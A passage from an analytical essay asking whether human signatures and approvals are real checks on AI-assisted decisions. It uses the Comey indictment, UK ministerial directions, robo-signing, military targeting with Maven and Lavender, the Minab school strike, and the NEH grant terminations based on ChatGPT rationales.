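Her signature didn't settle who had made the decision either. A government lawyer told the court that charging Comey was "her decision and her decision only", according to OPB's *New hurdle in Comey case as Trump’s Justice Department faces questions* (2025). Comey's lawyer had argued that she "did what she was told to do". If Comey's lawyer was right, her signature helped a superior present his decision as hers. Hollis's signature could similarly help a director who had changed the tool's settings present the resulting decision as Hollis's.

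In November 2025 Judge Cameron McGowan Currie dismissed the case, along with one Halligan had brought against New York's attorney general, Letitia James. Currie ruled that Bondi had no power to appoint Halligan because the time limit for interim appointments had run out while Siebert held the post. Judges elsewhere had found similar appointments unlawful but let the indictments stand because career prosecutors with valid authority had also worked on those cases. Nobody else had joined Halligan, so no prosecutor with valid authority stood behind the charges. Her colleagues' refusal had not prevented the indictment but made it much easier to overturn.

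Bondi tried to fix the problem by approving the indictments afterwards. Currie rejected this because it would let the government send "any private citizen off the street" to a grand jury and approve the result later. On appeal, Bondi called the appointment at worst a "paperwork mistake" that she had since "cured several times over" (Burnson, *Bondi Seeks to Revive Criminal Indictments of Comey, James*). When the appeals court heard the case in September 2026, two of the three judges appeared to agree that the improper appointment doomed the indictments (Law360, *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments*). By then Comey faced a separate charge of threatening Trump with a photograph of seashells (Goudsward, 2026, *US appeals court to hear DOJ bid to revive cases*).

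Still, Currie dismissed the case because of how Halligan got her job. If the Senate had confirmed her, her colleagues' absence would not have mattered to that ruling, though the courts had not yet decided Comey's other objections. A government can probably manage with one willing signer if it appoints that person lawfully.

### Officials who answer for money

The prosecutors could refuse only by risking their careers, but senior British officials have a way to object to spending without resigning. The top official in each government department is usually its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department uses public money. Treasury rules require accounting officers to consider whether spending is properly authorised, meets the standards expected of public bodies, gives good value and can work in practice. If a minister wants to go ahead with something that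 fails one of these tests, the official asks the minister for a written direction. The official then carries out the direction, but the minister is responsible for the decision, and the public auditor receives the papers.

In 1991 Tim Lankester, the senior official at the UK's overseas aid department, objected to spending £234 million on the Pergau dam in Malaysia. The foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, directed him to pay. The dam was built, but in 1994 the High Court ruled that the aid was unlawful. Lankester's objection had helped to make the affair public.

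Ministers issued few directions in the early 2010s. They issued more while preparing to leave the European Union, and more than a dozen in 2020, mostly for pandemic spending. On 7 July 2020 Jim Harra, the head of the tax authority, obtained two, one for a scheme that subsidised restaurant meals and one for a bonus to employers who brought back furloughed staff. He could not show that either would give good value. The rise in 2020 more likely came from ministers spending quickly on untested schemes than from officials becoming braver.

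A right to demand a direction would help Hollis if she suspected that the director had told the vendor to count every deposit as income. He would have to sign that policy or drop it, and she would not have to accuse him. However, a direction can make a wrongful act easier to carry out. An official who has a minister's letter might feel free to go ahead, as Fred Prozi did once Milgram's experimenter had accepted responsibility.

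US law puts more pressure on the person who signs. Before the federal government makes a payment, a certifying officer generally has to vouch that the facts are correct and the payment is legal. If the payment turns out to be improper, the officer may have to repay it personally. Officers can be excused if they relied on official records and could not have found the mistake with reasonable diligence. They can also ask the comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit office, for a ruling before they sign, which gives nervous officials an alternative to signing or refusing.

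Computers created a problem for this system decades before AI drafting, because nobody can inspect every payment in a batch of thousands. The audit office accepted that certifying officers would have to rely on automated systems, but it expected agencies to give them evidence that the systems worked. The law also lets agencies check a sample of smaller payments, and protects officers who rely on a properly run sample. An officer who does this is vouching for the automated system. That is sensible if she sees the system's error rates and can halt the batch, but it gives her little reason to think about any one person in the batch.

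Liability of this kind would probably not protect Pruitt. Certifying officers are liable for money the government should not have paid, not for money it wrongly withheld. If Hollis had the same liability, she could owe thousands of dollars for continuing a benefit by mistake but nothing for ending one by mistake, which would give her a financial reason to sign his order. To make her careful about both mistakes, the agency would also have to hold her accountable for wrongful terminations.

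### Experiments on signing

The best-known experiment on signatures is no longer credible. Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported in 2012 that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed an honesty pledge at the top instead of the bottom. In their field study, a car insurer's customers who signed at the top reported driving about 10% more miles, although higher mileage could raise their premiums. Some government agencies redesigned forms as a result.

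In 2020 the same researchers and two others reported finding no effect in five variations of the experiment, with 4,559 participants, or in a direct replication with 1,235. The next year, the blog Data Colada published strong evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

The claim that failed was about where on a form people sign, so these results don't show that signatures are useless. They do undermine the hope that an agency could make Hollis more careful by moving the signature box on her screen.

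In a 2011 study of consumers, Kettle and Häubl found that signing their names, rather than printing them, made people behave more in line with how they saw themselves. If the same is true of officials, signing could have opposite effects on different people. An official who sees herself as a guardian of claimants' rights might look again at Pruitt's file, while one who prides herself on clearing the queue might sign faster.

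Electronic signatures may have less effect than handwritten ones. In experiments that Eileen Chou published in 2015, people who signed electronically, for example by ticking a box or typing a code, cheated more than people who signed by hand. Chou attributes this to people feeling less present in a document they sign electronically. But her participants were vouching for their own behaviour, usually with small sums at stake, whereas Hollis would be vouching for a machine-generated account of somebody else's income and has nothing to gain by lying.

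None of these experiments measured whether people would refuse to sign. To find out, researchers could tell officials about an error in a draft order and randomly assign them to click "approve", sign by hand, or sign a certification that the order is correct. Repeating the test with officials who had not been told about the error would show whether signing also makes people look for errors.

### When one person signs thousands of files

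After the US housing crash, mortgage companies had to file sworn statements in court before they could take people's homes. Their employees signed these in bulk, a practice that became known as robo-signing. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for the lender GMAC, testified in a deposition that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, which is roughly one a minute for a full-time worker. He swore that he had personal knowledge of the facts, which he could not have had. In 2012 five large mortgage companies agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion with federal and state authorities over foreclosure abuses.

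Robo-signing had nearly every feature that should make a signature an effective check. One named person signed each document, on paper, under oath. The check failed because Stephan signed so many documents that he could hardly have treated each signature as a decision about someone's home. Hollis has twelve minutes for each file, but if the drafting tool let the agency double her caseload every year, she would have only a minute and a half after three years.

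Software could remove even that minute. If Hollis can select forty orders and sign them together, she decides once for the whole batch and may never consider whether to approve Pruitt's order in particular. An agency could even have the system add her signature to any order that passes the system's checks. An official's name can also appear on letters that someone else sends, as happened when US officials cancelled humanities grants in 2025.

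An official can let a person or machine sign for her without harm if she still makes the decision. In 2005 Justice Department lawyers advised that a US president may have an aide sign a bill for him with an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature, but may not delegate the decision to approve it. By that standard, Hollis could let software sign orders she had read and approved one by one, but not orders she had never opened.

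AI could also let a single willing signer do more without expert help. When career prosecutors refused to help Halligan, she lost their drafting and their knowledge of procedure as well as their signatures, and Reason argues that a colleague's help would probably have spared her the mistake with the two indictments. A good AI system might have caught that mistake, since it could draft the charge, find the deadline and warn her that the full grand jury had to see the final version. Experts who refused to help would then hinder a determined superior much less, because he would need only someone with the authority to sign.

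He would still need that person, so the rules on who may sign matter more as drafting gets easier. An agency could require a second signature from an official whom the director cannot replace, at least for orders that would end many people's benefits at once. It could also ban batch signing for any order that takes something away from a person, and have Hollis certify the specific fact the order depends on, which in Pruitt's case is where the March payment came from.

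## What approval of AI-assisted target lists shows

Armed forces use AI to help prepare lists of people and places to attack, which officers then approve. An officer who approves the wrong target may kill people, whereas Pruitt could appeal against Hollis's mistake. Soldiers also have a legal duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders. These are reasons to expect approval to be a better safeguard here than in a benefits office. Most of the evidence comes from anonymous sources, because armies keep their targeting secret.

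### How a target moves through Maven

The Maven Smart System is targeting software that the company Palantir makes for the US military. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes how it combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. The original Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, searched drone footage for possible hideouts. Since late 2024 the system has also used language models, at first Anthropic's Claude, and commanders can ask it for targets of a certain type, ranked by importance. A target goes through roughly five stages:

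| Stage | What the software does | What a person has to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Combines the data and marks objects | Whether the object is what the software says it is |
| Target list | Suggests targets and ranks them | Whether this is a lawful target worth attacking |
| Plan | Proposes a unit, a weapon and a direction of attack | Which plan to use |
| Approval | Lets the commander act from the same screen | Whether to strike now |
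| Assessment | Reviews damage reports and produces a new list | Whether to strike again |

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that Maven had replaced eight or nine separate systems. That saves a lot of time, but each handover between the old systems may also have given somebody a reason to ask what the target was. By the time a commander is choosing a weapon, the screen already shows the place as a target, and the remaining decision is mostly how and when to hit it.

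Fixed sites usually come from a list that the US military has built up over decades, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, maintains the list, and military lawyers scrutinise it. People look at the targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets, though Maven can speed up planning for an attack on a site that analysts chose years ago.

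Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in the first 38 days of the war with Iran. That is about 342 a day, or one every four minutes. The time available to review each target depended on the number of reviewers. Ten reviewers working ten-hour days would have had about 17 minutes per target, and fifty would have had almost an hour and a half.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The risk depends on staffing as well as software. An army could assign planners freed up by AI to check targets, but it may not want to if it bought the software to strike faster.

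### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known claim about review time comes from an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine about the war in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about an AI system called Lavender. The officers said that the army relied on Lavender early in the war to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people. The army approved its wide use after staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found about 90% correct.

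One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target and approving dozens a day. At that speed, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. The main check was that the target was a man, since the groups had no women in their military wings. If 10% of the names were wrong, this check could catch only the women among those 3,700 people. Spending longer listening for a male voice would not have caught more errors. More time would have helped only if the officers had used it to examine why Lavender had marked each person.

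The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes the military's statement that such systems are "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". Both accounts could be partly true, because an army can require independent examination while its officers are under too much pressure to do it. In that case, the requirement would mainly let the army blame an officer for skipping it.

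The officers' remarks about their own role are some of the only testimony from people who have approved AI-assisted killings. One said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Abraham also quotes an officer who had more trust in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had just lost a friend: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier."

The officer may have found the work easier because he felt less responsible for the deaths, which would fit Cummings's moral buffer, or because he thought a machine would choose targets more fairly than grieving colleagues would. The six people who chose to speak to a journalist are also unlikely to be typical of their colleagues. They may have felt more guilt, or had more reason to attribute the decisions to the machine.

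### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. According to satellite analysis by Amnesty International, cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), the school had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. Counts of the dead range from more than 150 to 182, most of them children.

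The Trump administration at first blamed Iran for the strike on the school. By 11 March, a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault, according to an official cited in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (NPR, 2026). CNN reported, citing two sources, that Central Command had worked out the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

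The outdated information had gone uncorrected for about a decade, although several people had chances to correct it. The table combines Albergotti's account of normal procedure with press reports that 25 Democratic senators cited in a July letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). It also draws on Cohen's CNN report from the same month, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

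| Check | What reportedly happened |
| --- | --- |
| Analyst's note, 2019 | The analyst wrote that the site seemed to have become a school, but in a tool with no connection to the targeting database |
| Later reviews of the site | Staff reviewed it several more times without updating the database |
| Scrutiny by lawyers | They would have removed a known school, but the military's intelligence described a naval base |
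| Review 24 to 48 hours before the strike | Reviewers could have asked for a computer comparison of satellite images, but it is unclear whether they did |
| Warnings that the intelligence was old | Senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" |

A lawyer or late reviewer could have felt fully responsible for this target and still approved it. Hollis has the bank record on page 31 of her own file, but the 2019 note wasn't in the database these people relied on. They would have had to look elsewhere, such as in Iranian business listings, where Reuters found the school. Making them feel more responsible might have led them to search more widely, but connecting the two databases would have been a more reliable fix.

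By contrast, if CNN's sources are right, the commanders knew the intelligence was badly out of date and approved the strikes anyway, in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. Even if they did not know that one of the targets was a school, their position was like that of an official who leaves page 31 unread because she suspects it would mean more work. The case also suggests that having software warn Hollis about an unidentified payment would do little if her superiors wanted the queue cleared and she could dismiss the warning.

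The Pentagon had also cut back an office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth polled top commanders before making the cuts in 2025, and that all of them told him to keep the programme intact. By August 2026 the department was considering restoring part of it. The commanders objected when asked, but Hegseth could ignore their advice, whereas he would have needed somebody's cooperation to carry out a strike.

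### Did AI play a part?

Critics quickly suspected AI, partly because the strike came days after a public quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists, and with good reason. The military had known about the site for years, so it didn't need AI to find it. Analysts had missed a new wall and a separate entrance in satellite images, as well as public information about the school. Albergotti adds that AI probably wouldn't have made this mistake, because it can take in much more information.

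Later reports support them on the main point. The analyst wrote the note five years before Maven gained its language models, and it was people who failed to pass it on. The New York Times quoted officials who thought new technology was an unlikely cause. But Albergotti, who blames intelligence staff, relies partly on how the military usually handles such targets. The commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings had at least as good a chance to prevent the strike as the intelligence staff did.

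The claim that AI would have done better is less certain. It might have if someone had told it to compare old and new images or search the web for the site, but a system that drew only on the targeting database would have repeated the error. Air Force Times cites 2024 Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Those figures are old, and recognising a vehicle is a different task from finding a school in a business directory.

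Klare writes that AI's role is unclear, but also cites a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. This is hard to reconcile with Albergotti's account of a list that people had compiled over decades, unless the software produced a new list from the old one. In that case, people made the mistake and AI repeated it in what looked like a new recommendation. An outsider can't tell which account is right without knowing what data the system received, as an expert told The National for *AI at war in Iran* (2026).

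### Who answers for the strike?

If the Pentagon blamed AI, nobody could punish the software, and its makers could reply that commanders make the final choice. A Lawfare article argues that the problem is the Defense Department's own conduct, so whether AI was involved is the wrong question.

Saying that a human approved the strike also does little to establish who is responsible. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, promised that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". From this, the public learns only that some person is responsible. Those involved can each point to somebody else, and what they say may be true. Whoever approved the strike on the school can say that the database listed a naval base. The analysts can say that one of them reported the change in 2019, and the people who run the database can say that it displayed a warning.

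On Thompson's approach, the next step would be to ask what each person knew and could have changed. The commanders would have the most to explain, because they had been warned and could have waited. The managers would also have to explain why they left an intelligence tool unconnected to the targeting database. The term "human error" can refer to either group's decisions or to an analyst's misreading of a photograph, so it can obscure a superior's decision just as "AI error" can.

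An investigator could ask those questions. In March, Hegseth said an officer would carry out what Just Security describes as an administrative investigation. A general from outside Central Command investigated and submitted a report in April, but Central Command was still holding it in July. An official told Cohen the report needed further examination because the failures went back years and involved several layers. Cohen's other sources said the Pentagon was in "damage control" and had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. The official said the investigation was meant to replace that review.

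The intelligence staff had reason to expect more trouble for finding a mistake than for leaving it alone. A year earlier, the Defense Intelligence Agency had carried out the same kind of review of US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and its findings contradicted President Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" them. The agency's director, Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job.

*Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission reached that conclusion about the school strike in September. A mistaken attack isn't automatically a crime, but the law of war requires attackers to take all feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that relying on outdated intelligence showed that the attackers had failed to do so, and the bypassed warnings would strengthen that argument. In October, Common Dreams'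 *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would not publish its findings until after the November elections. Trump had already said he didn't think "there can be a conclusive report".

### Early Maven strikes in Syria and Somalia

AI's part is clearer in other strikes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, describes one during the 2019 raid in Syria that targeted the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. A person approved the attack, but might never have considered it if Maven had not detected the vehicle.

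Shabibi then looks at Somalia, where, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, US special forces began using Maven in December 2017. Civilian deaths rose when the military introduced the system, and Shabibi found no evidence that it reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This counts against claims that AI has made air strikes safer for civilians, but it doesn't show that AI caused the extra deaths.

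The number of strikes Maven assisted remains classified, so outsiders can't compare strikes that used it with strikes that didn't. Strikes in Somalia also became more frequent at about the same time, after Trump loosened the rules for them in March 2017. If the number of strikes doubled and each killed a quarter fewer civilians on average, total civilian deaths would still rise by half. Maven may also have contributed to the increase in strikes by finding more targets, as it did in Syria. One of the officials who introduced Maven told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars, so approvers there may have been less strict with or without AI.

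### Refusals that leave no trace

Lavender and Minab do not show that officers rarely refuse, because the public hears about the approvals that go wrong. If a reviewer had noticed the school in Minab and taken it off the list, there would have been no strike to investigate, and the removal would probably have looked like routine maintenance of a secret database. Reviewers may remove targets this way every day. Others may delay a strike by asking for another satellite image, or quietly pass a target to someone more willing.

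These cases also include almost no measurements of how responsible approvers felt. The cadets in Salatino's drone experiment rated their responsibility, but nobody could actually die. Lavender's users described their work to a journalist but did not rate their responsibility. Accounts of Minab describe what people overlooked or ignored, which does not show how responsible they felt. A commander who bypassed a warning to save time could have felt very responsible for winning the war while hardly thinking about who was in the building.

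An army could learn more by recording every target that reviewers remove and why, and by planting a few false targets in exercises to see who objects. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the Minab strike, who may have said whether anyone had doubts beforehand, though they would have had reason to play down what they knew. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command has let only a handful of officers see what they said.

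## What officials did with AI-prepared grants, rules and ordinances

Civilian agencies are easier to study than armies, especially when they are sued. In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants, many of them for reasons ChatGPT had written. The lawsuits that followed revealed the officials' emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. The official whose name was on the letters had objected to many of the cancellations but then let them go ahead.

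### How two outsiders chose the grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) funds research, archives, museums and films. Congress gave the agency's chair the power to award grants, but the chair must first hear from an advisory council. In March 2025 the chair left "at the direction of President Trump", according to the American Historical Association, one of the groups that sued. Michael McDonald, the agency's general counsel, became acting chair. He estimates in the American Historical Association's *Videotaped Deposition of Michael P. McDonald* (2026) that the agency had terminated fewer than six grants in his previous 22 years there.

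Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". NEH staff rated the grants awarded under President Biden as low, medium, high or not applicable. McDonald and a colleague, Adam Wolfson, then spent much of two days on the ratings and looked up the original applications. They settled on 647 grants they thought appropriate to cancel.

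Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh wanted to cancel far more. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting office, were in their twenties and had never administered grants. Fox gave ChatGPT short descriptions of 1,162 grants, according to ACLS, another of the groups that sued. He asked "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and wanted a yes or no with an explanation of under 120 characters. He did not define DEI. Some of the explanations were very weak:

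| Grant | Why ChatGPT linked it to DEI |
| --- | --- |
| Digitising old recordings of Boston Pops concerts | It would share "valuable cultural heritage" |
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany | It would celebrate the architecture and culture of the period |
| Publishing the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | It "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |
| Digitising books with movable flaps | It would promote "inclusivity in digitization efforts" |
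| A film about baseball in the US and Japan | Baseball had helped to strengthen national identities and heal wounds |

ChatGPT flagged two of the 11 grants for heating and ventilation equipment that it assessed, Fortune (2026) reported, so it did not always answer yes. But asking whether something relates "at all" to a broad idea makes a yes more likely.

Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations into a spreadsheet under the heading "DEI Rationale". The spreadsheet listed 1,057 grants as involving DEI, including those that NEH staff had flagged. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the rationales.

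### The acting chair's objection

At a meeting on 28 March, Fox and Cavanaugh added "wasteful spend" as a reason to cancel grants. Fox then sent McDonald a list of about 440 grants that NEH staff had rated as unrelated to DEI. Three days later he wrote that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and would "prefer that you remain on our side". Cavanaugh later admitted that nobody at the top had been pressing them, according to Washington Technology's *Inside DOGE’s early days of pressure campaigns, rule breaking and ‘chaos’* (2026). He called the emails a "time-pressure tactic".

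McDonald and Wolfson reviewed the list using only the information in Fox's spreadsheet. If they had taken a full eight-hour day, they would have had about 65 seconds for each grant. They had to go through the list twice because McDonald did not know how to save his notes and sent back the wrong file.

On 1 April McDonald emailed Fox that the projects were "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI". He admitted he had not considered them individually, and recommended keeping every grant whose rationale made clear it had no DEI component. He named only a few to save, such as the papers of George Washington. Then he wrote that "it's your decision" whether to cancel any of them.

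Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the general recommendation. DOGE staff wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's name where a signature would go and sent them from an address outside the agency. McDonald had approved the text and agreed to let DOGE carry out the terminations, according to TribLive.

McDonald had therefore noticed that the reasons were bad, which Hollis might fail to do, but he stopped at a later step. His email suggests that he thought the decision belonged to DOGE, yet in his deposition he called Fox and Cavanaugh "consultants" and said that "the ultimate decisions were mine". Neither statement is a good measure of how responsible he felt. He may have written the email partly to protect himself, and by the time he testified, the government's defence depended on his having made the decision.

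McDonald was clearer about why he went along. He said that Trump had just won an election after campaigning on cutting waste, and that he would not have taken the job if he had meant to disobey an instruction to cooperate with DOGE. He also shared some of the administration's aims. He defended cancelling a summer course on the history of US environmental policy, and said that "a larger matter" was at stake in changing the agency's priorities. He therefore seems more like the engaged followers Haslam and Reicher describe than a passive instrument, although he went along with DOGE well beyond what he agreed with.

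### What the court made of ChatGPT and the signature

In May 2026, Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* that the mass termination of grants was unlawful. She found that it had punished grantees for viewpoints the administration disliked and discriminated against protected groups, and that DOGE had no legal power to cancel the grants.

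The government had suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. McMahon compared this argument to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it", and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not name one grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale, although many of the rationales were plainly bad.

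McMahon did not rule that using AI to review grants was unlawful in itself. Her reasoning about free speech would also apply to a person who sorted grants by asking the same question, and she included the staff's own DEI ratings in her account of the violation. The AI mattered more as evidence, because Fox had kept ChatGPT's answers and the court could see exactly what he had asked and how little thought had gone into each cancellation.

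On who decided, McMahon found that McDonald's name was "simply a fig leaf". Congress had given authority over grants to the chair, and the president's own orders gave DOGE only an advisory role. McDonald could not give DOGE his authority by letting it use his name. McMahon also thought it telling that he could not explain why some grants survived while similar ones did not. An agency could likewise ask Hollis why Pruitt's order came out as it did, and if she can't explain it, she probably didn't decide it.

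McDonald's objection failed in April 2025 but helped the grantees a year later. McMahon relied heavily on his email, because it showed that he disagreed with DOGE and believed he could not overrule it. If he had quietly accepted the list, the government could have argued more convincingly that DOGE had only advised him. Officials who can't stop an order can still make it easier to overturn by objecting in writing.

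This depended on somebody obtaining the email. The government at first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned generative AI, and produced about 3,700 more after McMahon ordered a fuller search. The termination letter she quotes tells grantees that their projects no longer fit the agency's priorities, but doesn't mention DEI or ChatGPT, so a museum that received it could not have known there was a one-line rationale to dispute.

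McMahon ordered the government to rescind the terminations. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. In August, she ordered the government to set aside 2.5% of the grant money for the lawyers' possible fees and postponed a final ruling on those fees until after the appeals.

### Diffusion, laundering or plain pressure?

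The moral buffer explains little of what McDonald did, since he didn't know a machine had written the rationales. He thought he was dealing with two people who were in direct contact with the White House.

The problem of many hands fits somewhat better. NEH staff had carefully distinguished between low, medium and high ratings, but Fox marked everything they had flagged as DEI. A staff member who rated a grant "low" might have been trying to protect it and ended up helping to cancel it. Some staff did not know the terminations were happening. The agency's chief information officer, whose spreadsheet DOGE had used, said so in an apology to one group of grantees. Still, once the documents came out, it was not hard to tell who had made the decisions, so the confusion came more from secrecy than from the number of people involved.

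The case for agency laundering is stronger. This means distancing oneself from a suspect decision by attributing it to a process or person one chose. If DOGE did this, it did so mainly through McDonald, and it hid ChatGPT's role. Fox told McDonald that "we flagged" the grants "upon review", which made ChatGPT's answers sound like human judgement. The government blamed ChatGPT only when it had to defend itself in court.

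DOGE probably used McDonald's name because the law required the agency to act, rather than to avoid questions. In May 2025, DOGE boasted about the grant cancellations on its official social media account and claimed $163 million in savings, which suggests that it was not trying very hard to hide its part in the decision.

Pressure from above best explains the cancellations, and would probably have led to them even without AI. Fox was already searching grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot" before he first met McDonald. Once "wasteful spend" became a ground for cancelling, DOGE no longer needed to link a grant to DEI. It listed roughly 1,477 Biden-era grants for cancellation, or about 97%, and spared only about 40. With so few spared, the method of selection can't have made much difference to the total.

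AI saved DOGE some work, though not much. If a person needed five minutes to read each grant description and invent a reason, two people could have finished all 1,162 in about six working days. But Fox and Cavanaugh were in a hurry, and the people best qualified to help them were the NEH staff who had rated many of these grants as unrelated to DEI. ChatGPT let them proceed without the staff's cooperation.

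The Justice Department lawyers who refused to sign in the Adams case also faced pressure from above, but they saw colleagues refuse. McDonald had Wolfson, who agreed with him about the list but was no more willing to stop it. DOGE also never made McDonald sign anything. He only had to not object while someone else typed his name, which is easier to live with than signing 1,400 letters.

He could have withdrawn his permission, insisted on reviewing every application, or resigned. The president might then have replaced him, as he had the previous chair. But DOGE would have had to find another acting chair or send the letters without one, and either would have been harder to present as an ordinary agency decision.

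Using AI may have made it easier for McDonald to object, because he could point to visibly absurd rationales. A stronger model or a better question would have produced more plausible ones, and grantees might have been worse off as a result, since in Caspar's experiments even a mundane reason for an order made people much more likely to obey it.

### Did anyone successfully reject AI-prepared work?

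McDonald partly succeeded. DOGE ignored his general rule about weak rationales, so his appeal to accuracy failed to save hundreds of obscure projects. But the grants it kept included the one for George Washington's papers, which he had marked by name. He had argued that cancelling such projects "would not reflect well on any of us". That appeal to blame may have saved a few famous archives, although DOGE might have spared Washington's papers without his help.

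Officials elsewhere have caught an AI system's mistakes. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that DOGE had built a tool to find federal regulations to delete, and that the housing department had tried it on more than 1,000 sections of its rules. An employee there said the tool had misread the law in several places. This doesn't show that anyone with the power to approve the deletions refused to do so.

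Clear refusals are as hard to find here as in military targeting, because they seldom leave a public record. If McDonald had persuaded Fox to drop the whole list, nobody would have sued, and the spreadsheet would not have become public.

### Ordinances in Kingsland

Like McDonald, the city council in Kingsland, Georgia, didn't know what it was approving. In November 2026 the publication Transformer reported on transcripts from the city, where AI drafted ordinances in minutes. The city manager claimed that every ordinance undergoes review, but nobody had told the council, which votes on them, about the AI's role.

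Council members who don't know that AI prepared an ordinance can't feel less responsible because of it, but they may check the ordinance less than they should. A long, well-organised ordinance used to be evidence that somebody had spent days on it and had probably thought about how it fitted the city's other laws. Members who still judge drafts by their length and organisation will trust one that took minutes as much as one that took a week.

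The manager's assurance doesn't settle much unless we know who reviews the drafts, how long the review takes and how often a draft fails. Kingsland could attach a note to each ordinance on how staff drafted it and which existing laws they compared it with. This would take almost no work. The note might give members an excuse if the ordinance turned out badly, but at present they lack the information to ask the right questions.

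On 9 March 2026 Kingsland's mayor and council adopted rules for where developers can build data centres. Less than two months later the city was considering suspending them for 90 days, according to News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026). Staff had concluded that they needed to look further at how the rules fitted the city's zoning regulations and whether the city should have taken extra procedural steps first, and the city manager apologised.

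News4JAX doesn't mention AI, and people have long written ordinances that clash with other laws, so this isn't evidence that AI made the mistake. But members are unlikely to catch this kind of mistake when they vote, because the text of the ordinance wouldn't show that a step in the process was missing.

### Twelve minutes for a federal rule

Some officials want to produce federal regulations much faster. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Transportation Department planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini. The department's top lawyer reportedly told staff, "We want good enough," and said a rule didn't need to be perfect or even very good.

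One plan for using AI in federal rulemaking allotted 12 minutes of human review to a proposal. Hollis has the same 12 minutes to review a two-page order about one man. At 250 words a minute, an official could read 3,000 words in that time. A proposed rule with its legal and economic justification can easily run to 30,000 words, which would take two hours to read without checking any sources. The reviewer would have to rely on a summary, which the same AI system might have written.

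A rule has protections that Pruitt's order lacks. US agencies must usually publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to the important ones before the rule takes effect, and opponents can challenge the final version in court. Companies and campaign groups with a stake in the outcome may read the proposal more closely than any official. These protections are less likely to help people who have no lobbyists. An agency that issued proposals ten times as fast would also give outsiders ten times as much to read. If it used AI to answer their comments, it could complete the process without any official thinking hard about an objection.

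These protections also work poorly for deletions. If a system wrongly concludes that the law no longer supports a safety requirement, the people who benefit from that requirement may not know it exists. An official who had worked on it would know, but 12 minutes leaves little time to find her and ask.

In October 2026 an Agriculture Department official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable". If the concern is that people can't keep up with the system, an agency could also slow it down, hire more reviewers, or reserve human review for decisions where mistakes do the most harm. Dropping approval would at least be more honest than a 12-minute review everyone knows is a formality. Agency leaders could not shift blame to a junior official who signed a rule she had no time to read. But a leader who wanted an unlawful rule would not need anyone else to approve it.
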